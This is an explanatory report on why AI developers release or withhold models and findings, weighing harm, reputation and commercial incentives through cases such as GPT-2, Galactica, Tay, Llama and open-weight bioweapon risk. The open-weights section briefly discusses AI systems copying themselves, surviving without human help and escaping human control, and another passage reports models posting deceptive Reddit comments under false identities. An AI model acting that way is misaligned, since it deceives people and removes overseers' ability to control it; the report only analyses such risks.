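# How Reputation and Funding Shape the Release of AI Research

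## What AI developers release and who decides

Organisations that build and study artificial intelligence (AI) produce trained models, research papers, datasets, test results and records of what went wrong. They make some of this public and keep the rest private. In this report, release means making any of these available outside the organisation that produced it. Withholding means any decision not to release, including delaying release, restricting access, redacting a text or softening it.

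AI developers withhold research for several kinds of reasons. A harm-based reason is that release would make injury to others more likely or more severe. A reputation-based reason is that release would bring the developer blame, ridicule or distrust. A commercial reason is that release would help rivals, cost too much or reduce revenue. In public, developers mostly cite harm. The companies, foundations, governments or investors that supply the money, computing power or data the research depends on may also care a good deal about what is released.

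### Forms of release and withholding

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open weights", anyone with adequate hardware can download, run and alter it. Many developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can then log and limit what users do, or cut them off.

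| What the developer holds | What release gives outsiders | Common ways of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The power to run, study and modify the model | Refusal; smaller versions first; access by application |
| Access through a service | The model's answers, without its inner workings | Selected customers only; limits on use |
| Papers | The method and the argument for it | Refusal; an embargo; missing details |
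| Code | The means to repeat or extend an experiment | Partial code, for instance without the part that trains at scale |
| Data | A view of what the model learned from | A small sample; an encrypted copy |
| Test results | Evidence of what the model can do and where it fails | Omitted tests; scores without methods; softened wording |
| Incident reports | An account of what went wrong | Delay; redaction; a summary in general terms |

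Developers usually publish test results in a system card, the document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and other groups, lists several ways to delay a release in its guidance on publication. Researchers can wait until safeguards are ready, release weaker versions before stronger ones, or announce a release date in advance. They can also hold the work until some outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result, or promise only to reconsider the question on a given day. A public release date binds researchers more tightly than a promise to wait for safeguards, which leaves them to judge when the safeguards are good enough.

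Softened wording is the hardest form of withholding to spot. Readers can see when a developer refuses to publish a model that everyone knows about, and a black bar on a page shows them where text was removed. But if "the filter failed in four tests out of ten" becomes "performance varied across tests" before publication, readers can't tell that anything changed.

### Solaiman's scale

The best-known map of these options is a few years old. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a system that generates text, images or other content into six levels, and placed well-known systems according to how their developers first released them:

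- Fully closed. Nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and sometimes nobody outside knows that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher started here.
- Gradual or staged release. The developer moves in steps from smaller or restricted versions to the full one, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2.
- Hosted access. Users type into a simple interface and get a result, as with the image generator Midjourney.
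- API access. Outside programs can query the model and sometimes adapt it. OpenAI first released GPT-3 this way.
- Downloadable. The weights are public, but the developer keeps other parts, such as the training data.
- Fully open. Weights, data, code and documentation are all public. The language model BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers built together, is an example.

More openness makes outside audits and research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. A model does not always stay at the level of openness its developer chose. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

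Solaiman also found that from 2018 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be released more openly, while larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be more closed. Closed releases became more common after GPT-2. Solaiman suggested that this may be because powerful models pose greater risks, but also pointed to the number of large companies that could by then build such models and keep them closed. Concern about harm and commercial interest would explain the trend equally well.

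The scale measures availability, which is only part of what outsiders need. *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper Solaiman also worked on, distinguishes release from access, meaning whether people have the resources to run a system, can operate it, and can get useful results from it. Downloadable weights are of little use to a university department that cannot afford the machines to run them.

The closed end of the scale has also changed since 2023, when a fully closed system was mostly one that outsiders could only read about. Developers now use unreleased models themselves, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies have models far more powerful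 than those they sell, and people inside both were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

### Who decides

In a company, the researchers who did the work are usually the first to propose releasing it, and their managers decide whether a release is worth the time. Lawyers look for trade secrets, personal data and liability. Policy staff think about legislators and regulators, and communications staff think about wording and timing. Any of these people may slow or change a release for reasons the others do not share and may never hear.

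The largest developers add a formal safety review for their most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's executives, who also have to think about revenue, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

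Outsiders can't always tell who does the studying. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that neither side disputed that senior staff in separate teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

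Anthropic's comparable set of rules is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, which suggests that a company can easily change such rules. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic said that the members' job includes providing a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

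Researchers at Google DeepMind often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

University researchers have more freedom to decide what to release, but less help in deciding. They normally choose what to submit and when. An ethics board may have approved the project, but these boards exist to protect study participants and, as the Partnership on AI notes, generally review projects before the research begins. They are largely not responsible for judging whether someone else could misuse the results. Journals and conferences choose what to accept and can attach conditions, such as a statement on the work's social impact or the release of its data. A conference that requires public data may reject researchers who withheld theirs out of caution. The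 press office, which is involved last, seldom determines whether a paper appears, but it strongly influences which findings newspapers notice.

### The norm of open publication

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, developed an unusually strong habit of sharing their results freely. They posted papers online as preprints, before journal review, and often released the code too. This made good scientific sense because most experiments in the field run on computers, so a colleague with the code and data can repeat one, find a mistake in it or build on it within days. Researchers also defended the habit when they thought it was under threat. Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that charged for access.

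Publishing openly also helped researchers' careers. A public paper establishes who got a result first, and other researchers can only cite and extend work they can read. Its author can also point to it when applying for another job, unlike an internal memo. The Partnership on AI worried that a talented young researcher might choose an employer with no risk review, because publishing everything is better for a career. As a partial remedy, its guidance suggests that researchers who delay a paper could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text, and use that later to prove when they had the result.

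Companies gained recruits and standing. They could also gain market power, since a firm that gives away software on which everybody else builds has a head start. Some of the recruiting benefit survives in a changed form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says that a reputation for safety helps a company hire. He writes that many of the people Anthropic hired came because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so, but he gives no figures.

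Among published papers the norm has grown stronger. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. The rise began before the conferences brought in checklists on reproducibility, and the checklists did not measurably speed it up, so custom probably did more than rules. (The method counted a link to code without testing whether the code was complete or still there.)

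But conference papers include only the work researchers chose to submit. Coakley and colleagues also found that the share of papers with at least one industry author had declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies may now publish mainly material that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. The habits shown in a field's published work could therefore keep improving while more of its important work went unpublished.

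*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their data, computing power, models and the effects of those models. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may be due to harder questions and a different set of companies, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the amount of computing power it used for training in the 2024 edition but not in 2025. Most developers reported test results, though often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

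By late 2026 the leading developers had moved far from the old norm, though they still announced some results. When an Anthropic mathematician used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem, the announcement came in a tweet rather than a preprint, as Hammersley (2026) notes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

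### Incentive, motive and stated reason

That purpose is a stated reason, the justification an organisation gives in public. It may or may not be the actual reason for the decision. An invented case shows how a stated reason differs from an incentive and a motive.

A company builds a model that can imitate any voice from a few seconds of recording, and decides not to publish the weights. The company sells voice software and would lose customers if the weights were free. This is an incentive, a gain or loss that comes with a decision whether or not anyone considers it. The research director who makes the decision is thinking about fraud, because her father lost his savings to a telephone fraudster. Her concern about fraud is her motive, the consideration that actually moves her. The company's blog post cites the danger of fraud, so the stated reason matches the motive. If the director thought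 only about sales, her motive would be different, but the incentive and the blog post would be the same.

Outsiders can often work out a developer's incentives and can always read its stated reason for withholding research. Motives are harder to determine, and the people who approved a decision may each have had a different one. An incentive to withhold therefore does not show that a safety argument is insincere, only that the argument would have been convenient whether or not it was sincere. The Partnership on AI's list of things that could go wrong with cautious publication includes a company protecting its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

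### Withheld models and withheld findings

The effects of withholding also depend on what the organisation holds back. Withholding a model prevents people from running it, building on it or abusing it. When the organisation instead withholds a finding, such as a test result or the cause of an accident, people may go on using the model without learning something that would have changed how they used it. This problem is most serious with an unfavourable finding, one that makes the organisation or its products look worse.

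A developer can publish a finding without releasing the model that helped produce it. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. A developer can also sell a model while withholding its test results. Outside evaluators are one safeguard against this, but Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what those evaluators may publish, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. The companies' reason was commercial, as they were worried about trade secrets.

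The risk of harm is a more natural reason to withhold models than findings, because people cannot misuse a model they cannot run. The reason also applies to a finding that shows people how to cause harm, such as the details of a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the discoverer of a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public afterwards. A failure rate alone helps an attacker much less, and it may be what a customer or regulator needs.

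Withholding a model often means withholding findings too, because only the developer can study a fully closed system and outsiders can't make their own discoveries. Disclosure promises can have the same gap. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its safety findings "with each frontier model release", which sets no date for findings about a model it never releases. Such models can still do damage. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". After such an incident, the developer holds most of the records of what its model did, and other people see only what it chooses or is required to share.

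## Withholding to prevent harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Others come from a general idea, because a capable person who learns that something can be done may be able to work out the details. Repeating public information can also be hazardous if it draws attention to an especially effective way of doing damage, since attackers have far more options than they can examine.

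Bostrom's category of information hazards is too broad to define a harm-based reason for withholding research. It includes embarrassment hazards, such as damage to a firm's brand, and the danger that a competitor will learn something useful. A company that hides a failed safety test to protect its share price is responding to an information hazard, but it isn't protecting the public. The category is also too narrow, because Bostrom set aside harm from false information, and one common fear about language models is that people will use them to produce falsehoods. It also fits a model's weights poorly, since they are more like a machine than a statement.

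A harm-based reason for withholding research concerns only injury to other people, which includes fraud, harassment and political deception as well as physical harm. Both true and false information can cause such injury. A developer can be sincere and still be wrong about the danger. Bostrom took these hazards seriously, but also warned that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders want to avoid scrutiny.

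### The marginal-harm test

A real danger does not by itself justify withholding, because people also lose something when they can't use a model or read a paper. Withholding is justified when the fall in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the benefit lost:

(probability if released − probability if withheld) × size of harm > benefit lost

Suppose a company has built a model that writes unusually persuasive messages. The company estimates a 3% chance of a major fraud campaign in the next year if it publishes the weights, and a 1% chance if it doesn't, since criminals have other tools. Such a campaign would cost its victims $500 million, so withholding the weights reduces expected losses by $10 million. Researchers and businesses would have gained $4 million from the model over the same year, so the company should withhold the weights.

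Then a rival publishes an equally good model.

| | Before the rival's release | After the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a campaign if the company releases | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of a campaign if the company withholds | 1% | 2.9% |
| Expected harm that withholding prevents | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Benefit lost by withholding | $4 million | $1 million |
| Better choice | Withhold | Release |

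The model is as dangerous as it was before. A campaign would still cost $500 million, and the chance of one after the company's release is still 3%. But criminals can now use the rival's model, so withholding this one prevents very little. The relevant harm is the marginal harm, meaning the harm that this release adds to what would happen anyway. The relevant benefit is also marginal, and it falls in the example because researchers can use the rival's model too. Even with only $1 million of benefit at stake, withholding would have to lower the probability of a campaign by more than 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

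This reasoning can go wrong when several developers use it at once. If each expects another to release, each can conclude that its own release adds almost no harm, and together they may release something that none would have released alone. A developer therefore has to consider how its decision will affect what the others do.

A company can publish withheld weights later, but it can't take them back once they are public. If it expects to learn more about the danger soon, a short delay may be worthwhile even when the expected harms and benefits of release are close. This is the main argument for staged release. Solaiman describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. Stages have no standard length, though substantial research usually takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

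### What a harm-based decision looks like

A developer that sincerely applied this test would be likely to do the following:

- Withhold only the dangerous part. Keeping back anything harmless deprives people of a benefit and prevents nothing. If the danger lies in the weights, the developer can usually still publish the test results.
- Name who could misuse the work, and how. Withholding lowers the probability of harm only if some people could do damage with the model but not without it. A fraudster who can't program may be such a person. An intelligence agency that can train its own model is not.
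- Share the work with defenders, such as the people who build spam filters. Their preparations reduce the harm if the model leaks or a rival copies it, and a few trusted recipients add little risk.
- Say what would end the withholding, such as a working safeguard or an equivalent release by someone else, because marginal harm changes over time.

None of these signs is conclusive. A detailed account of possible attacks can itself be hazardous, so a careful developer may show it to only a few people. A small laboratory may not have the staff to vet outside researchers. And a developer withholding its work for commercial reasons could do everything on the list if it thought the effort was worthwhile.

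### GPT-2

OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold its language model GPT-2 is one of the best-documented cases of AI research being held back to prevent harm. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 117 million for its predecessor. When OpenAI gave it the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fluent continuation in which a fictional Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz explained the discovery. Users often needed several attempts to get text that good.

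On 14 February OpenAI published a paper, some code and the smallest of four versions of its language model. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It did not describe its approach as staged release until May, and by then other groups were building similar models.

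| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others released |
|---|---|---|
| February | The version with 124 million parameters | |
| May | The version with 355 million, and sample outputs from all four versions | Training code and smaller versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles |
| August | The version with 774 million | A copy of the largest GPT-2, by two students at Brown University |
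| September | | A model with 1.6 billion parameters, by the software company Salesforce; the largest Grover |
| November | The version with 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI spent part of this time looking for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, divided possible misusers into people with few skills, people who could build a tool such as a spam program, and well-resourced groups with long-term aims, including government-sponsored ones. They monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted it, in which case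 OpenAI's warning had led people to discuss misuse.

This evidence is weakest for the well-resourced groups, which the researchers considered the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They acknowledged that such groups are very hard to observe.

OpenAI also let four outside research groups study the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a restricted interface. Researchers at Cornell University picked out GPT-2's most readable news stories and showed them to members of the public. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked stories, credibility rose less between 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters than between 355 million and 774 million.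 The 774-million version, which became public in August, therefore already carried most of whatever danger lay in credible fake news.

A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce text consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the output much harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI's own detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version of GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues expected detection to become harder as models grew.

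### The objection to "responsible disclosure"

In its announcement, OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for the coordinated disclosure that security researchers practise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected to the comparison later that month. It argued that there was no software maker to warn, because the weakness was society's readiness to believe convincing false text, and that OpenAI had given no date or plan for a full release. EFF also argued that no delay would lessen the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model anyway, while everyone else remained poorly informed about it.

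EFF also criticised how OpenAI had withheld the model. The company had let a few journalists use the full model but not academics, and the press had responded with headlines about a robot apocalypse. OpenAI had published a list of general dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. EFF wanted academics to have full access, and doubted that any organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively.

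EFF was right that the comparison failed. Its claim that delay could not help was too strong, because over the next nine months researchers built detectors and studied how readers react to generated news. But OpenAI had not promised any of this in February, and some of the work happened despite its restrictions. For example, the team that made Grover wanted to study GPT-2 but found OpenAI's terms of access too limited for its research, so it built its own model. The team then showed that Grover could detect its own fake articles with 92% accuracy.

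By November, the decision looked more like a sincere attempt to prevent harm than it had in February. Releasing a small version of the model had kept the withholding fairly narrow from the start, but the analysis of who might misuse it, the access for outside researchers and the successive stages of release all came later.

### Motives and reception

More is known about OpenAI's motives than about the motives behind most such decisions. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* studies GPT-2 and two later attempts to control how researchers share their work, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff trying out GPT-2 in 2018 had compared it to deepfakes, but for text. Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Cameron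 became more worried that winter, after using it on a laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Brexit.

But Cameron also said that withholding was "a symbolic thing". OpenAI staff expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to caution before then. They were also in a hurry to frame the discussion first, because in January 2019 Google researchers had published a post that listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of their new method.

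The symbolic motive is to prevent harm from later models. Even if releasing GPT-2 would have done little marginal harm, withholding it could be worthwhile if this made researchers more careful with something far more dangerous five years later. OpenAI was open about this motive, and its announcement said that the field would eventually have to address the question of what to publish. But the same argument could justify withholding almost anything, including a harmless model. The precedent could also backfire. EFF feared that large companies would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less.

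Many researchers suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to promote itself. Calling a model unusually dangerous implies that it is also unusually good, and academics already resented how much credit company laboratories received. GPT-2's methods were conventional, and on one standard measure of word prediction it was only slightly better than the previous best. OpenAI was moving away from being a non-profit and raising capital that year, and some onlookers assumed it wanted to attract investors.

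Opponents of new restrictions mostly told Shevlane that restrictions were futile because someone else would soon build the same thing. They seldom claimed that AI research was harmless. Their argument was about marginal harm, and it was partly right for GPT-2.

### The student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone persuaded him not to. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and he told Shevlane that the mystery around the model had made copying it more attractive. Bostrom had warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire in this way. The work took about 200 hours and around $43,000 of computing power, which Google provided for free. Another student who received free computing power from Google thought the company wanted to show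 off its chips.

OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, called Leahy and explained the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still intended to publish. Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make extremely capable AI safe. The researcher conceded that releasing the model would do little direct harm, but argued that AI researchers needed to learn patience before dangerous systems arrived. This convinced Leahy at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the new norm, so he did not release the model.

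His copy turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's original, so the decision prevented little or no direct harm, and any good it did was in setting a precedent.

Some companies also followed OpenAI's lead. The Israeli firm AI21 held back its own large model out of respect for OpenAI's judgement, though it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. But two students at Brown who had wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get access published their own copy of it in August. One of them thought a patient person could train such a model for under $10,000.

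Shevlane estimates that staged release made malicious people wait four to seven months longer to download a model like the largest GPT-2. OpenAI waited nine months, so for about the last two it was in much the same position as the company in the example after its rival's release. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models was one reason for the final release. In their report's conclusion, Solaiman and colleagues instead attributed it to the lack of misuse, the useful applications, work on detection and cooperation with other researchers, although they acknowledged elsewhere that secrecy could not stop motivated people from copying the model.

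Researchers found little visible misuse of GPT-2, but that doesn't show whether delaying its release was worthwhile, because they would have found the same thing if the model had never been dangerous.

### Publishing the warning without the details

Researchers can also publish a warning and withhold only the information needed to cause the harm. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reported that a model for finding new medicines could also design highly toxic compounds. The team normally used the model to avoid toxicity, and had not considered this kind of misuse until the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited them to speak. They ran the experiment on a computer and made none of the compounds. Their article outlines the finding but omits the details that would most help someone repeat it.

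The researchers withheld the list of compounds, which Bostrom would call a data hazard. They accepted what he would call an idea hazard, since readers with bad intentions would learn that such a thing was possible. Publishing the idea also warned drug companies with similar models and officials responsible for weapons treaties, who could not prepare for a danger they hadn't heard of and didn't need the list to understand it.

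This withholding has no end date and doesn't need one, because the compounds will stay dangerous and few legitimate readers lose anything by not seeing them. OpenAI had a harder problem with GPT-2, because researchers wanted to study the same weights that might have helped a propagandist.

### Open weights and biological weapons

The possible harms are now much larger than those of fake news. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or similar weapons. The post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written soon afterwards, applies a version of the marginal-harm test to publishing the weights of models with that ability.

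The author estimates that such releases would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, meaning averaged over all possible outcomes. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the author takes to have killed about 30 million people. The author thinks the releases would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.3 points, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to carry out such an attack.

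If each life lost is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the author doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. These figures alone would favor withholding the weights, but the author concludes that release would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers can examine and alter an open model in ways that a company's paid service does not allow, and their work might reduce the risk that much more powerful AI systems will escape human control. Still, the author would not campaign for release, because the danger is certain and the benefit is doubtful.

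This conclusion depends on the size of the later risk. The author expects AI takeover and related dangers to kill about 20% of humanity, again as an average. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion deaths, and research that lowered the figure by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so people who agree about biological weapons can still disagree about the conclusion. One reader replied that safety researchers had mostly worked with smaller open models and had barely used the weights of the largest ones. If that is right, developers could publish only their small models and preserve most of the research benefit.

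The author compares a world with these open models to one without them, where closed models have good safeguards. This comparison suits a government deciding on a rule for everyone. A company whose rival has already published similar weights faces a different choice, because its own release might add only a few of those 100,000 deaths.

The author thinks open weights would probably do more harm than good once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. The author also thinks giving safety researchers better access to closed models would weaken the case for open ones. For now, the author wants developers that publish weights to remove dangerous virology from the training data, and guesses that this could cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

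## Withholding to avoid embarrassment and blame

The marginal-harm test covers only the effects of a release on other people, but developers also care about their own reputations, which gives them a reason to withhold research that could make them look careless, foolish or dishonest.

People tend to blame a company when its product hurts someone. But sometimes nobody can trace the harm to its source, and sometimes people ridicule a developer for a harmless output.

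| | Traceable to the releaser | Not traceable to the releaser |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Microsoft's chatbot Tay posts racist messages under the company's name. Both reasons to withhold apply. | A fraudster downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write scam emails. Only the harm-based reason applies. |
| Harmless | A search company's chatbot announces that elephants lay the largest eggs. Only the reputation-based reason applies. | Someone uses a downloaded model to write a dull birthday poem and claims to have written it. Neither reason applies. |

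Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI in 2022, used the elephant example to show staff how chatbots make things up, according to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*. The fraudster and the poem are invented.

If a developer could release its work anonymously, it would no longer need to withhold the work to protect its reputation, but any risk of harm would be just as strong a reason to withhold it.

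Harm can be hard to trace to a particular model even when investigators have all the text. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines 1,532 comments that researchers secretly posted on Reddit using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some comments claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. The public archive doesn't record which model wrote which comment, so outsiders can't tell which company's model produced the worst ones.

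### The releaser's calculation

A developer that thinks only about its own interests can estimate the value of a release like this:

gain from release − (chance of a publicised failure × loss from that failure)

Suppose an established company and a start-up have built the same chatbot. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Established company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | 50 | 50 |
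| Chance of a publicised failure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from that failure | 400 | 20 |
| Expected loss | 120 | 6 |
| Expected result of release | −70 | +44 |

The established company has more to lose because a failure could make customers doubt its other products. It should release the chatbot only if the chance of a publicised failure is below 12.5%. The start-up has few customers and no other products, so it would gain from releasing the chatbot even if failure were certain.

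This calculation doesn't include harm to other people. The chatbot is equally dangerous whoever releases it, and an outsider who saw the established company hold back might wrongly conclude that it cared more about safety.

The calculation also assumes that withholding costs nothing, which stops being true when a rival releases something similar. If the established company would lose $80 million of business by staying out of the market, releasing the chatbot, at an expected loss of $70 million, becomes the better choice even though the chatbot is no safer or more accurate than before.

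### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that learned from its conversations with people on Twitter. Within 24 hours it was posting racist messages and expressing sympathy for Hitler. Two days after the launch Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

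Tay became a standard example of a chatbot released too early. In December 2022, Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* cited Tay as a reason for Google to be careful. But the article did not quote anyone at Google making that connection, so any effect of Tay on Google's decisions is conjecture.

### Galactica

On 15 November 2022 Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online. According to *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025), it was a set of six language models for scientific work, the largest with 120 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on material that included 48 million scientific papers, and said it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopaedia articles.

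Scientists began posting Galactica's mistakes within hours of its release. It cited papers that did not exist and attributed some of them to real researchers. It wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about proteins. Vice reported that Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found its answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone, and called this dangerous on Twitter. He feared an era of "deep scientific fakes". A false medical paper under a real doctor's name could hurt someone, while the text about bears was only embarrassing.

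Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November. It did not withdraw the models, which it said were still available to researchers, and The Conversation noted that anyone could still use the code. A determined fraudster could therefore still produce fake papers. Most of the people who lost access had been trying prompts out of curiosity and might have posted the results.

This looks like an attempt to stop the embarrassment, but it could also reflect a narrower concern about harm. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that the company had wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it". Casual visitors to a website are more likely to be misled than researchers who download a model and read its documentation.

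Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was angry with the critics. When the demonstration closed, he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", and added, "Happy?" The statistician Andrew Gelman criticised this reaction in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* and pointed out that Meta, not its critics, had chosen to close the demonstration.

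LeCun replied in the comments that the Galactica team had been so distraught that it took the demonstration down itself, and that neither the public relations staff nor the managers of Meta's research laboratory had made the decision. He was in a position to know, though his account also relieved the company's management of responsibility. If his account is right, a few researchers were trying to escape personal attacks, and protecting Meta's brand may have had little to do with the decision.

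LeCun also complained that people had asked Galactica about the benefits of antisemitism and about eating crushed glass, and then presented the answers as a threat to society. Gelman thought these were legitimate tests, since Meta had wanted the public to find the model's weaknesses.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Galactica's withdrawal. ChatGPT also made things up, as OpenAI admitted in its announcement, but it gained an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Pineau said Galactica had made up less than other models, and she blamed its reception on a gap between what people expected and what a research project could do. Meta had helped create those expectations. On the day Galactica launched, LeCun tweeted that it would generate a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

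Critics may also have judged Meta more harshly than they would have judged a less familiar company. LeCun thought some of them were prejudiced against anything connected with Meta. But the two products also differed in purpose, publicity and design, and nobody has compared reactions to the same model released under two companies' names, so any estimate of how much Meta's reputation contributed is conjecture.

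Galactica's effect on Meta's next language model is better documented. When Meta released Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun said that when Meta had last made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face". Senior figures rarely cite reputation so openly as a reason for restricting a model. But the remark was a retort on social media, and Meta may have had other reasons.

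A week after the release, someone posted a link to Llama's weights on the forum 4chan. The access form had done little to keep the model from people who might misuse it, but Meta could still say that it had not given the weights to everyone. A restriction can protect a developer from blame even when it fails to prevent harm. Meta soon relaxed its restrictions, releasing Llama 2 for commercial use in July.

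### LaMDA

Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021, but by late 2022 the public could try it only through three narrow demonstrations in an app. After ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Dean answered that Google was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because it faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

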